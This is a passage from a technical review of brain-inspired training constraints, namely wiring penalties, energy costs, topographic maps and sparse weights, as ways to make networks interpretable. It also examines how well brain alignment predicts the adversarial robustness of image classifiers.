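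- The network might divide into modules, groups of units with many connections inside the group and few to the rest. Researchers silence one module and see which abilities suffer.
- The circuits might be small. A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers delete everything that the behaviour does not need and count what remains.
- Units with similar responses might form clusters on a map. The useful test here is whether silencing a cluster has the effect that its responses would lead one to predict.

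These properties do not always occur together. A network can have clean modules whose units each respond to several things, and a tidy map can show where responses occur without showing how the network produces them.

### Neurons that mix variables

There is little reason to expect that training a network to match neural recordings will produce units that each respond to one thing. The usual similarity losses score a layer's activity as a whole, so rotating that activity changes every unit without changing the score. A stricter loss that matched each unit to a particular neuron might not help either, because many neurons' responses are also hard to describe.

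Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, found that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. The mixing is linear if the effects of these aspects simply add up, and non-linear if they don't. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, recordings show mainly non-linear mixing, which is also the useful kind.

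Suppose an animal remembers a cue m, which is 0 or 1, then sees a cue v, also 0 or 1, and must turn left if they match and right if they differ. One neuron signals m and another signals v. A later neuron that adds these signals with weights p and q gets 0 and p + q on the two matching trials, and p and q on the other two. Both pairs have the same total, so no threshold can separate the matching trials from the others. Adding a neuron whose output c is 1 only when both cues are 1 solves the task, because m + v − 2c is 0 on both matching trials and 1 on the other two.

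MIT's *Complex brain function depends on flexibility* reports that a computer model from the same research could learn only a handful of tasks without such neurons, which supports the general point. Mixing may also be useful when no task requires it. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixing lets a population of neurons represent information more reliably and efficiently, and predicts that it is widespread in the brain.

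How common mixed selectivity is depends on the brain area. In monkeys doing a memory task, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found more neurons with mixed selectivity in the prefrontal area than in the parietal one (*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*). *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that, during a navigation task, neurons across the posterior cortex combined memory with vision, in some regions more than others. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, cite evidence that neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT) line up with the separate factors that generate an image. Copying individual IT neurons might therefore yield units that are fairly easy to interpret, while copying prefrontal neurons probably would not.

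### Charging for long connections

A wiring cost acts on the connections themselves. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, used one in a method they call brain-inspired modular training. They place the units of each layer along a line of length A and stack the layers a distance y apart. The length d of a connection is the sideways distance between its two units plus y. The loss is

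total loss = task loss + λ × (Σ d|w| + Σ y|b|),

where w is a connection's weight, b is the constant added to a unit's input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If A is 0, all connections have the same length, and what remains is L1 regularisation, a standard penalty on the absolute size of the weights that drives many of them to zero.

In the experiments with formulas, A was 2 and y was 0.1. A weight of 0.5 between two units, one directly above the other, adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the first sum. The same weight across a sideways distance of 1.5 adds 0.5 × (1.5 + 0.1) = 0.8, or 16 times as much.

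Gradual changes to the weights can leave a unit far from the units it is strongly connected to. In these experiments, the training program therefore picked the six most strongly connected units in each layer every 200 steps and swapped each with whichever unit in that layer would shorten the wiring most. The units keep their connections when they swap places, so swapping doesn't change what the network computes.

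One of the tasks was to learn two formulas at once from four inputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³.

The trained network had two separate parts, one leading from x₂ and x₄ to y₁ and the other from x₁ and x₃ to y₂. A connection between the parts would have raised the penalty without improving the predictions. Someone who did not know the formulas could have seen from a drawing of the network which inputs affected which output. In another task, the network had to calculate the distance between two points, and a single unit in its third hidden layer tracked the quantity under the square root.

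The most fully explained network was a classifier that separated two crescent-shaped groups of points. Training left it with six useful hidden units. Liu and colleagues wrote the whole classifier as a formula, then deleted each weight in turn to see how the boundary between the groups moved. Every deletion caused errors, so none of the weights was superfluous.

The penalty cost some performance:

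| Task | Without the method | With the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate formulas | Loss 0.0058 | Loss 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared terms | Loss 0.000011 | Loss 0.000085 |
| Distance between two points | Loss 0.00012 | Loss 0.0013 |
| Small transformer inferring a slope from one example | Loss 0.000072 | Loss 0.00018 |
| Addition modulo 59 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% correct | 98.0% correct |

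Liu and colleagues call the drop modest. That is fair for accuracy, but the loss on the distance task rose nearly elevenfold, which might be too much for a precise scientific model.

### When visible modules are not yet an explanation

Two of Liu and colleagues' other networks looked just as orderly but were harder to explain. The first learned addition modulo 59, in which totals wrap round at 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. It had three clearly visible modules. When the researchers silenced one module at a time, accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. They found this surprising and compared the modules to voters whose majority corrects errors.

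The comparison to voting does not fit the results well. If three voters are each usually right, any two of them should still do well without the third. Perhaps each module only narrows down the answer. Two of the modules arranged the numbers in a circle. If such a module scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the right one, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score 0.994, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. A module with the numbers in a different order would confuse different answers, and only the combined scores would single out the right one. The drawing of the network is compatible with both explanations, so checking this would take further experiments.

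The other network learned to combine the 24 possible reorderings of four objects and used only nine units to represent them. Each reordering can be described by a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries, and Liu and colleagues present the matching count as exact agreement with theory. In their appendix, however, the best linear conversion they found between the matrices and the nine units' activity left 56% of the units' squared activity unexplained. One unit clearly showed whether a reordering was even or odd, but the network's mechanism was less simple than the matching count had suggested.

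The structure is also sensitive to the starting weights. For modular addition, changing them by about a millionth noticeably changed the connections in the later layers, although the general tree-like shape remained. A researcher who has explained one trained network may therefore have to start again with the next.

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the method helps software find circuits. He trained five versions of a small network on handwritten digits: one with no penalty, and others with L1 alone, L1 and distance, L1 and swapping, and all three. The software then searched for the units that detect closed loops. It ran the network on a 3, replaced one unit's activity with its activity for an 8, and measured how far the output moved toward the output for an 8. It did the same with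 5 and 6.

Nainani reports that the full method gave better and sparser circuits than the alternatives and let the software find them faster. Because L1 alone was among the alternatives, the improvement is not just an effect of sparse weights. But the test cannot establish that the chosen units detect loops. Turning a 3 into an 8 or a 5 into a 6 adds a stroke at the lower left, so a unit that responded to ink there would also pass. Adding pairs of digits whose loops are in other places would help to distinguish units that detect loops from units that respond to ink at the lower left.

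A network can also be modular without having single-purpose units. Achterberg and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, gave the units of recurrent networks positions in three-dimensional space and trained the networks on simple tasks with a penalty on wiring. The networks became modular and "small-world", meaning that most connections are local but a few shortcuts keep any two units only a few steps apart. Units with similar functions also ended up near each other. Yet the units had mixed selectivity, each responding to a mix of task variables, as many cortical neurons do. The wiring penalty made the networks more like the brain in both respects, but only the modularity makes a network easier to interpret. Someone could work out what a module does without being able to say what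 any unit in it represents.

### Non-negative activity and the price of energy

A biological neuron's firing rate cannot be negative, and every spike uses energy. Whittington and colleagues proved that, in a simple setting, these two constraints are enough to make each unit respond to at most one variable.

Their theorem concerns independent variables e₁, e₂ and so on, each with mean 0, the same variance σ² and values from −a to a. Each unit's activity is a weighted sum of these variables plus a constant baseline. Activities must never be negative, and their variances must add up to a fixed total C, so the network can't save energy by setting all activity to zero. Energy is the average of the sum of the units' squared activities.

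The average of a squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its average. Since the total variance is fixed, a network can save energy only by lowering the baselines, and each baseline has to be high enough to cover the worst case. For two variables that range evenly from −1 to 1, here are two ways of representing them with two units:

| Code | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total variance | Sum of squared baselines | Energy |
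| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | e₁ + 1 | e₂ + 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Mixed | 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + 1.4 | 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ + 1.4 | 0.67 | 3.92 | 4.59 |

Unit 1 of the mixed code reaches its lowest point when e₁ is −1 and e₂ is 1. Without a baseline its activity would then be −1.4, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. The mixed code carries the same information but uses 72% more energy. If activity could be negative, both codes could do without baselines and would use the same energy, 0.67. In general, with M_jk for the weight of variable k in unit j,

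energy = (1 + a²/σ²) × C + a² × Σ |M_jk| |M_jl|,

where the sum covers every unit j and every pair of different variables k and l. It is zero only if no unit responds to two variables.

The published paper had a second theorem, about a network that receives only mixtures of the variables. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in its proof. In a corrected version, Whittington and colleagues show that the theorem is false unless each unit's activity is a linear function of the variables. Their counterexample uses u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, where e₁ and e₂ are the variables. Four units represent the positive parts of u, −u, v and −v, so one unit of each pair is silent while the other is active. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other recovers u or v exactly, and no unit needs a baseline. Every unit mixes both variables, yet the code uses half the energy of the best linear code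 with readout weights of the same overall size.

The counterexample matters because many artificial networks also set negative values to zero. Four units for the positive parts of e₁, −e₁, e₂ and −e₂ would use exactly as much energy as the four mixed units in the counterexample. Energy therefore favors neither code, so if such a network separates the variables, something else must cause it to do so.

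In practice, networks trained under these constraints often separated the variables. Whittington and colleagues added penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights to the task loss. Without the weight penalty, a network could shrink its activity and compensate with very large weights. They scored each unit by dividing the information it carried about the variable it encoded most strongly by the total it carried about all the variables. A unit with 0.9 bits about colour and 0.1 bits about size would score 0.9.

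In networks with six variables and one hidden layer, units became selective for single variables only when all the constraints were present. In deeper networks that received distorted inputs, the variables stayed mixed in the early layers and became separated in the later ones. Networks that compress and reconstruct pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes separated the six factors underlying the scenes about as well as specialised methods, and often better.

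Sparse activity did not have this effect. For the two variables in the table, with no baselines, the usual sparsity penalty (total absolute activity) averages 1.00 if each unit represents one variable and 0.94 if the units represent u and v, so it slightly favours mixing. But Whittington and colleagues found that sparse activity separated mutually exclusive categories as well as their own constraints did.

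In a later theory, *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the variables are independent and explained when separation should fail. They found that, for units that respond linearly, separation depends mostly on whether the extreme values of the variables occur together. Take two uncorrelated variables between −1 and 1 and a unit that adds them up. If both are sometimes −1 at once, the unit needs a baseline of 2, and 2² = 4 is more than the 1² + 1² = 2 that two separate units need. If their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs a baseline of only 1.2, and 1.2² = 1.44 is less than 2, so mixing is more efficient. In one of the team's examples, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed.

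Experiments with non-linear networks showed the same tendency. In one, the network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When all combinations occurred equally often, different units handled region and position. Leaving out the corners of the 9 × 9 table of combinations led units to handle both, but leaving out the diagonal did not.

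This is discouraging for networks trained on natural data, where many extreme combinations never occur. For example, no animal is both among the longest and among the lightest, so a network that must represent length and weight would save energy by mixing them. It would also be hard to tell whether a large network had separated the variables behind ordinary photographs or text, because nobody has a complete list of them. In these experiments, the researchers could measure separation because they had chosen the variables.

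### Maps of similar units

A topographic loss asks only that neighbouring units respond alike. A simple version takes every pair of units i and j and compares two numbers: r_ij, the correlation between their responses, and c_ij = 1/(1 + distance), their closeness on the map. Then

topographic loss = ½ × [1 − corr(r, c)],

where corr is the correlation across all pairs. The loss is 0 if similarity follows closeness perfectly and 1 if it does the opposite.

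A low topographic loss shows that the layout is good, but doesn't by itself show that the computation has become simpler. For example, suppose three units are in a row, one step apart. The responses of P and Q have a correlation of 0.8, those of Q and R 0.6, and those of P and R 0.1. In the order P, Q, R, the closeness values for these pairs are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.33, and the loss is 0.02. In the order P, R, Q, the most similar units are the farthest apart, and the loss is 0.86. The units and their connections are the same in both orders, so the network computes exactly the same thing.

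Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained *TopoLM*, a language model, to predict the next word fragment while keeping its units' responses smooth across a two-dimensional sheet. The units formed clusters that responded to recognisable kinds of text, and the clusters' arrangement closely matched that of the human language system. The researchers suggest that a single spatial objective could explain how that system is organised. This would be important for neuroscience, but its value for interpretability depends on whether the clusters have separate functions.

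Evidence from vision shows that brain-like constraints need not make a network easier to interpret. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) fitted a smooth map to the internal representation of an image-recognising network. Much like the human visual cortex, the map had regions selective for faces and for scenes, and a large-scale layout based on the size of objects and whether they are alive. They conclude that such regions may be parts of one continuous representation rather than distinct modules.

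Topographic maps seem to affect task performance little enough to be practical. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a version of BERT that restricts how far signals travel across its sheet of units, and reports topographic order in every layer without a significant loss of performance. *TopoNets* (2025) extends a topographic loss to several image classifiers and to language models, including GPT-Neo-125M. The resulting classifiers performed much better than earlier topographic ones with a similar degree of order, though this is easier than matching the best ordinary network.

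*Topoformer* presents spatial order as one reason that a brain is easier to interpret, at a naive level, than an artificial network. Researchers can use a map to decide where to look first, as neurologists have long used maps of cortex to predict which abilities an injury is likely to affect. To show that a map explains a language model, someone would have to silence a cluster that responds to, for example, verbs and find that the model gets worse at verbs and little else. They should then compare the result with an ordinary model that has lost the same number of its most verb-selective units. If the damage is equally specific in both, the map has made those units easier to find but has not made the mechanism more separable.

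### Sparse weights without the biology

Some of the clearest progress on making circuits interpretable comes from a method that isn't meant to resemble a brain. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero. Each unit then has few connections, so there are fewer paths to follow.

The team pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do each of a set of simple tasks. They compared sparse models with dense ones, in which most weights are not zero, that predicted text about equally well. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit from a model severely impaired its performance on the task. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary, which is a stronger result than a drawing or a map can give. Sparse weights also made the activity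 passing between layers sparser, although the training did not directly require this.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same idea to single weights. In a dense model, one weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each. The researchers tested a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model with 70 million parameters. They could explain many individual weights in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. They also count the zero weights as explained, which makes the total look better than it is, since a missing connection needs no explanation. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights also passed their tests, which is the more informative finding.

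Sparse models lose some ability in exchange for being easier to interpret, and the models in these studies are much smaller than those in everyday use. The OpenAI team partly addresses this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Linear maps called bridges convert the activity of one model into that of the other at each layer, and training rewards good predictions from any mixture of sparse and dense layers. A researcher could then study a circuit in the sparse model and check whether changing it has the expected effect in the dense one.

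None of this needs distances, maps or energy budgets. Engineers were penalising and pruning weights long before anyone called it brain-inspired, although brains do have sparse connections. Biology's distinctive contribution is the idea of penalising long connections more than short ones. An L1 penalty is the same for equal weights within a module and between modules. A distance penalty is larger for the weight between modules, because the modules lie apart, so it adds pressure to keep them separate.

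The distance penalty seems to help on small problems. When Liu and colleagues pruned networks trained on a toy regression task, networks trained with the penalty had a lower loss than those trained with L1 alone for the same number of remaining weights. Adding unit swapping did not clearly improve pruning further, but it made the drawings of the networks easier to read. The full method also fitted the data better than L1 alone, so the tidier structure did not reduce accuracy in that comparison.

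Whether the advantage holds in language models is an open question, and the weight-sparse transformers offer a good way to settle it. A researcher could train two of them with the same number of non-zero weights and the same performance at predicting text, but apply a distance penalty to only one. If the penalized model had smaller circuits, or modules that were easier to remove without side effects, the penalty would be worth using. If the two models differed only in how neatly their units were arranged, sorting the units of the ordinary sparse model after training would work just as well.

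## Comparisons of networks that already exist

Hundreds of trained image classifiers are free to download, so researchers can study brain alignment without training anything. They score each network on its resemblance to a brain and on its accuracy or robustness, then calculate the correlation between the two scores. If resembling a brain makes networks robust, one might expect the more brain-like networks in a large collection to be more robust.

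Comparisons of existing networks lack the controls of a training experiment. Two downloaded networks may differ in architecture, training images and whether they had adversarial training, and any of these can change both alignment and robustness. Accuracy is a particular problem because robustness is usually the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, so a more accurate network starts from a higher level. The result also depends on how the researchers measure alignment.

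### Alignment and robustness across 144 networks

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, is the largest comparison of this kind. They scored 144 networks from Brain-Score, a public benchmark, on 105 of its tests. Its neural tests compare a network with recordings from visual cortex, and its behavioural tests compare it with the answers of people or monkeys. Its engineering tests measure performance on tasks such as classifying degraded photographs, without reference to a brain.

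The team attacked every network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of them black-box. The attacks could change each pixel by at most a quarter of a grey level, half a grey level or one grey level. These limits are lower than usual because stronger attacks would have driven many networks close to zero and left little to compare. The table gives the share of the variation in robustness that each group's average score explained:

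| Average score | Quarter of a grey level | Half a grey level | One grey level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

A 9.4% share of variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If both scores follow bell curves, the more brain-like of two randomly chosen networks would also be the more robust about 60% of the time. Under the strongest attack this falls to about 55%, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance. The engineering scores predicted robustness best under the weakest attack, possibly because they include ordinary accuracy and a very weak attack leaves good classifiers ahead of bad ones.

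The figures also depend on which networks are in the collection. In an earlier version by Hoak and colleagues, with 118 networks, neural scores explained up to 13% of the variation and engineering scores up to 27%.

Some individual tests correlated better with robustness than the averages did. Under the strongest attack, the best neural test measured how well a network predicts V2 responses to natural textures. The best engineering tests measure whether a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. Several behavioural tests use pictures of objects with scrambled outlines, which are harder for people to recognise than for networks. Networks that had the same difficulty as people tended to be more robust, at least to weak attacks. Tests based on fMRI usually had the most negative correlations with robustness, although Shao and colleagues had made networks more robust by training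 them on fMRI responses.

Hoak and colleagues call the best tests strong predictors, but the scale on their chart of the correlations runs only to about 0.4 in either direction, and a correlation of 0.4 explains 16% of the variation. With 105 tests, about five would look significant by luck at each attack strength. The results for shape and texture are more believable than that suggests, because several related tests gave similar results.

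Hoak and colleagues also mapped the networks by their scores on all the tests. The robust networks formed a tight cluster, while the vulnerable ones were scattered. The team infers that a specific kind of alignment leads to robustness and that developers could train for it. However, the collection included adversarially trained networks, whose shared training could have made them both robust and similar to one another. In that case, raising an ordinary network's scores on these tests might not make it robust.

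The collection also lacks some of the most deliberately brain-like networks. Hoak and colleagues left out seven networks with a built-in model of V1 because their gradients were altered or masked, which kept AutoAttack from running properly. They suggest that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of such networks. That is possible, but Dapello, Feather and colleagues had averaged gradients over several noisy runs to guard against this problem, and an attack that does not run properly cannot measure robustness.

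### Better classifiers, worse models of IT

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at naming objects were also better at predicting responses in inferotemporal (IT) cortex. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this was still true by comparing 104 networks on three sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score. It found that as networks had become more accurate on ImageNet, they had become worse at predicting IT responses.

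The team repeated the comparison with 135 networks and recordings from 95 neurons in two other monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs but looked at many different points in each, so every part of the picture fell in turn on the area the neurons were sensitive to. This produced a map of which parts of a photograph made the neurons fire. The trade-off between accuracy and IT prediction appeared again in both monkeys. Networks trained without labels, or trained to resist noise or adversarial attacks, did no better than the others.

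The maps suggest why. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and surroundings that usually go with faces. In highly accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background. In 2014, learning to recognise objects at all probably made a network more like IT. Later gains in accuracy may have come partly from the network using anything in a photograph that helps predict its label, such as the grass around a cow.

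Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks with an extra loss term based on human behaviour. Players of an online game called ClickMe had marked which parts of about 200,000 photographs were important for recognising the object, which gave a map of important areas for each photograph. The researchers made a similar map for the network by calculating how much each pixel affected its answer. The training program blurred both maps to several degrees, put them on the same scale, set negative values to zero and penalised the squared differences between them.

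On average, the six networks predicted IT significantly better than the best of the 135 others, with no loss of accuracy. They still explained only 50–60% of the variance in the neurons' responses. The neurons in the new recordings came from regions selective for faces, which are not an ImageNet category, and this could have biased the comparison. But the same trade-off appears in the three Brain-Score datasets, so the choice of neurons probably does not explain the whole result.

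### Whether robust networks resemble the brain more

If robustness and brain alignment go together, adversarial training should also bring networks closer to the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* tests this with a measure that ignores activity irrelevant to telling objects apart. It uses recordings from V4 and IT in two monkeys, with 100 neurons each, taken in response to 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories.

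For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, the researchers found the direction in the neurons' activity that best separated the two. A picture's position along this direction, called its decision variable, measures how car-like or plane-like the picture was for that monkey. They did the same for each network, then correlated the network's positions with the monkey's within each category. Two observers can classify every car correctly and still have a low correlation if the cars that are borderline for one are obvious for the other.

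Noise lowers any such correlation. To correct for this, the researchers split each observer's neurons or units into halves and divided the correlation between observers by the correlation between halves of the same observer. For example, if two observers correlate at 0.3 and the halves of each correlate at 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5.

| Comparison | Average decision-variable correlation |
| --- | --- |
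| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more similar to each other but no more similar to the monkeys. Among the 43 ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70), which agrees with the trend Linsley and colleagues found using a fitted readout. Both results come from few animals, and two monkeys give only one estimate of how similar two brains are.

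Robust networks can also differ from people in how they categorise. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made pictures designed to split pairs of adversarially trained classifiers. They gave each classifier in a pair a different target category, say lion for one and race car for the other. A search program then adjusted the inputs to an image generator to minimise

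−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two classifiers. The loss is low only when each classifier is confident of its own target. With four classifiers and eight categories, this produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two target categories, with ten people judging each picture.

The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The four classifiers predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make them disagree, and did no better on pictures that all ten people put in the same category.

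These figures are low partly because of the test's design. Each picture tested two classifiers against each other, and every human answer agreed with exactly one of them, so the four classifiers' scores had to average 50%. One classifier could still have matched people well while the others did badly. In the team's simulations, a classifier with human-like categories scored about 86%, so none of the four stood out as human-like.

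A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people significantly more often, but with only 17 networks, a correlation would have to be close to 0.5 to be significant. The study also included no ordinary networks. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work in which people usually agreed with the robust network when it and an ordinary network classified a picture differently, so adversarial training may make networks' categories more human-like but still leave a large gap between networks and people.

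### How fragile IT neurons are

Comparisons between robust networks and brains usually assume that the brain's own responses are robust. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, neural representations, tested this by attacking neurons in a monkey's IT cortex. They defined the sensitivity of a recording site i as

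sᵢ(ε) = average over images of max |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|,

where rᵢ(x) is the response to image x and the maximum covers every change δ with an L2 size up to ε. They divided this by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary images. A value of 1 therefore means that the worst small change moves the response about as far as it typically varies from one photograph to another. The same division makes spikes per second comparable with the arbitrary scale of an artificial unit.

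Finding the worst change for a unit is straightforward because an attacker can calculate gradients through the network. Nobody can do this for a neuron, so the team attacked a model of the neurons and improved the model over six days:

1. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a linear readout to 21 IT sites.
2. For each site, they computed the small image changes that would most raise or lower the model's predicted response.
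3. They showed the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each and counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each image appeared.
4. They retrained the model on these responses and repeated the process the next day with new images.

At ε = 1, attacks on the last day moved the responses 2.7 times as far as attacks on the second day did. The model was still imperfect, so the largest possible shift must be at least as large as the measured one.

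Noise could have made the neurons look too sensitive. Responses vary randomly, so the average absolute difference between two showings is positive even when the alteration has no effect. The team therefore counted a difference as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random differences then cancel out, and any wrong predictions make the sensitivity look lower than it is.

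The units of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, but the units of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The team attacked the units with full access to their gradients but attacked the neurons only through a model, so a better attack on the neurons could only widen the gap between them and the adversarially trained units.

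The changes were very small. Turning one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of √3 (about 1.73), because a pixel has three colour values. A change of size 1 spread evenly over a standard 224 × 224 image alters each value by about two-thirds of a grey level. When 50 people tried to tell whether two images were identical, they detected changes of this size 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

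Slightly larger changes, averaging 4.0 in size, could make an image from a site's least preferred category evoke as strong a response as one from its favourite category. At a size of 10, the altered images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for images from their favourite category, even though most of the altered images did not look like members of that category.

Guo and colleagues see this as an apparent paradox, since primate vision seems robust while the neurons behind it are fragile. They suggest that primate vision may be less robust than people think, or that some unknown mechanism corrects errors across the population of neurons or in a later brain area.

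Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. They say one would arise only if a few IT neurons could signal an object's category. If the monkey still recognised the objects, as they assume, recognition must depend on many neurons together or not on IT at all. They add that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

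A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that a later brain area averages 100 neurons that all respond to dogs, and that the image change that most affects each neuron has nothing in common with the changes that most affect the others. An attacker who can change the image only by a fixed amount has to divide that change among 100 directions, and can move the average only 1/√100, or a tenth, as far as the same amount of change could move a single neuron. But if a decision depends on a small difference between two units, tiny shifts in opposite directions can change the decision although neither unit has moved much.

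The comment is right that the experiment does not show that primate vision is fragile. Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time and did not test whether the monkey misidentified anything. Their measurements still matter for resemblance terms, because a readout that reproduces single neurons could also reproduce their fragility. A small sample may include too few neurons to reproduce the protection that comes from combining many of them. Lonnqvist and colleagues raise a similar concern about judging networks by their similarity to small samples of neurons, and call for larger recordings and more behavioural tests.

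### Measures that disagree

All these comparisons depend on the alignment score used, and different scores rank networks differently. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) examined 80 networks that had been scored on all 69 measures. The correlation between two measures averaged only 0.198 and was negative for some pairs. The similarity between a network's attention and people's, as in the ClickMe data, did not correlate significantly with any other measure it was compared with.

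The team concludes that if the measures are sound, alignment has several dimensions and a network can be human-like in one and not in another. Noise could account for part of the disagreement. Random error lowers an observed correlation to

true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2),

so if both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. That would not explain the negative correlations.

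Brain-Score's overall score is the average of a network's neural and behavioural scores, but it mostly reflects the behavioural scores because they vary much more. They explained 95% of the variation in the overall score, compared with 33% for the neural scores. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because the scores are correlated.) The two top-ranked networks were only 71st and 75th on the neural score. When Ahlert and colleagues instead averaged each network's rank on the individual measures, the new ranking correlated at only 0.47 with the original. A researcher who correlated robustness with "brain-likeness" could therefore get different answers from the same data, depending on how the measures were combined.

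Even a single measure with plenty of data can pick the wrong network. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using simulations in which they knew the right answer. They fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out, adjusting a linear map from each network's activity, much as a readout does. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial judgements, as variable as real ones, and refitted all 20 networks to these from scratch. If the method works, the network that generated the judgements should predict new ones best.

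The method identified the network that had generated the data in less than 80% of the simulations, even with millions of judgements. This is far better than the 5% expected from guessing, but the errors were not random, as some networks tended to score best on data that others had generated. Avitan and Golan attribute this mainly to the linear map, which changes how a network arranges the pictures and can make different networks look alike. The maps also left some networks with more usable dimensions than others.

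These simulations were of behaviour, and Avitan and Golan note that the noise in neural recordings is harder to simulate. But the neural scores of Linsley and colleagues also rely on a fitted map, and it was fitted to far fewer pictures. Small differences in such scores are therefore weak evidence that one network is more brain-like than another.

The choice of which networks to compare may also explain why studies disagree about the benefit of adversarial training. To choose their starting model of IT, Guo and colleagues compared layers of ResNet-50 networks trained against attacks of different strengths. The same layer of the same network scored best on all three of their criteria, which were CKA, a fitted readout, and how well attacks on the network transferred to the neurons. The strength of adversarial training therefore affected how closely a network resembled IT when the architecture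 was fixed. Linsley and colleagues and the decision-variable study found no benefit from adversarial training, but they compared networks that also differed in many other ways.

### Comparing these results with the training experiments

Guo and colleagues found that IT responses are far more stable than those of an ordinary network but no more stable than those of an adversarially trained one. This fits the training experiments quite well. Matching IT responses could make an ordinary network more robust, as Dapello and colleagues found when they trained on IT recordings, but it may add little to adversarial training, as in the simulations by Mineault and colleagues.

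The finding that robust networks are no closer to V4 and IT is harder to reconcile with the training experiments, but it does not contradict them. There may be several ways to become robust, and copying IT could be one while adversarial training produces another. If so, adversarially trained networks should resemble each other closely and monkeys only weakly, as they do.

The weak correlation across networks does not refute the training experiments either. Consider an invented example, in which a resemblance term raises both alignment and robustness in an older network and in a newer one:

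| Network | Brain alignment | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 0.40 | 20% |
| Older, with the resemblance term | 0.45 | 25% |
| Newer | 0.30 | 30% |
| Newer, with the resemblance term | 0.35 | 35% |

The term adds five percentage points to accuracy under attack in both cases. But someone who compared only the two ordinary networks would find the less brain-like one more robust, because newer networks in this example are better for unrelated reasons. Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks, where higher accuracy went with worse IT prediction among existing networks, but adding a loss term improved IT prediction without reducing accuracy.

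Measurement error and a narrow range of scores can also hide a relationship. The 43 ordinary networks in the decision-variable study had an average similarity to the monkeys of 0.29, with a spread of only 0.05, so none was nearly as similar to a monkey as another monkey is.

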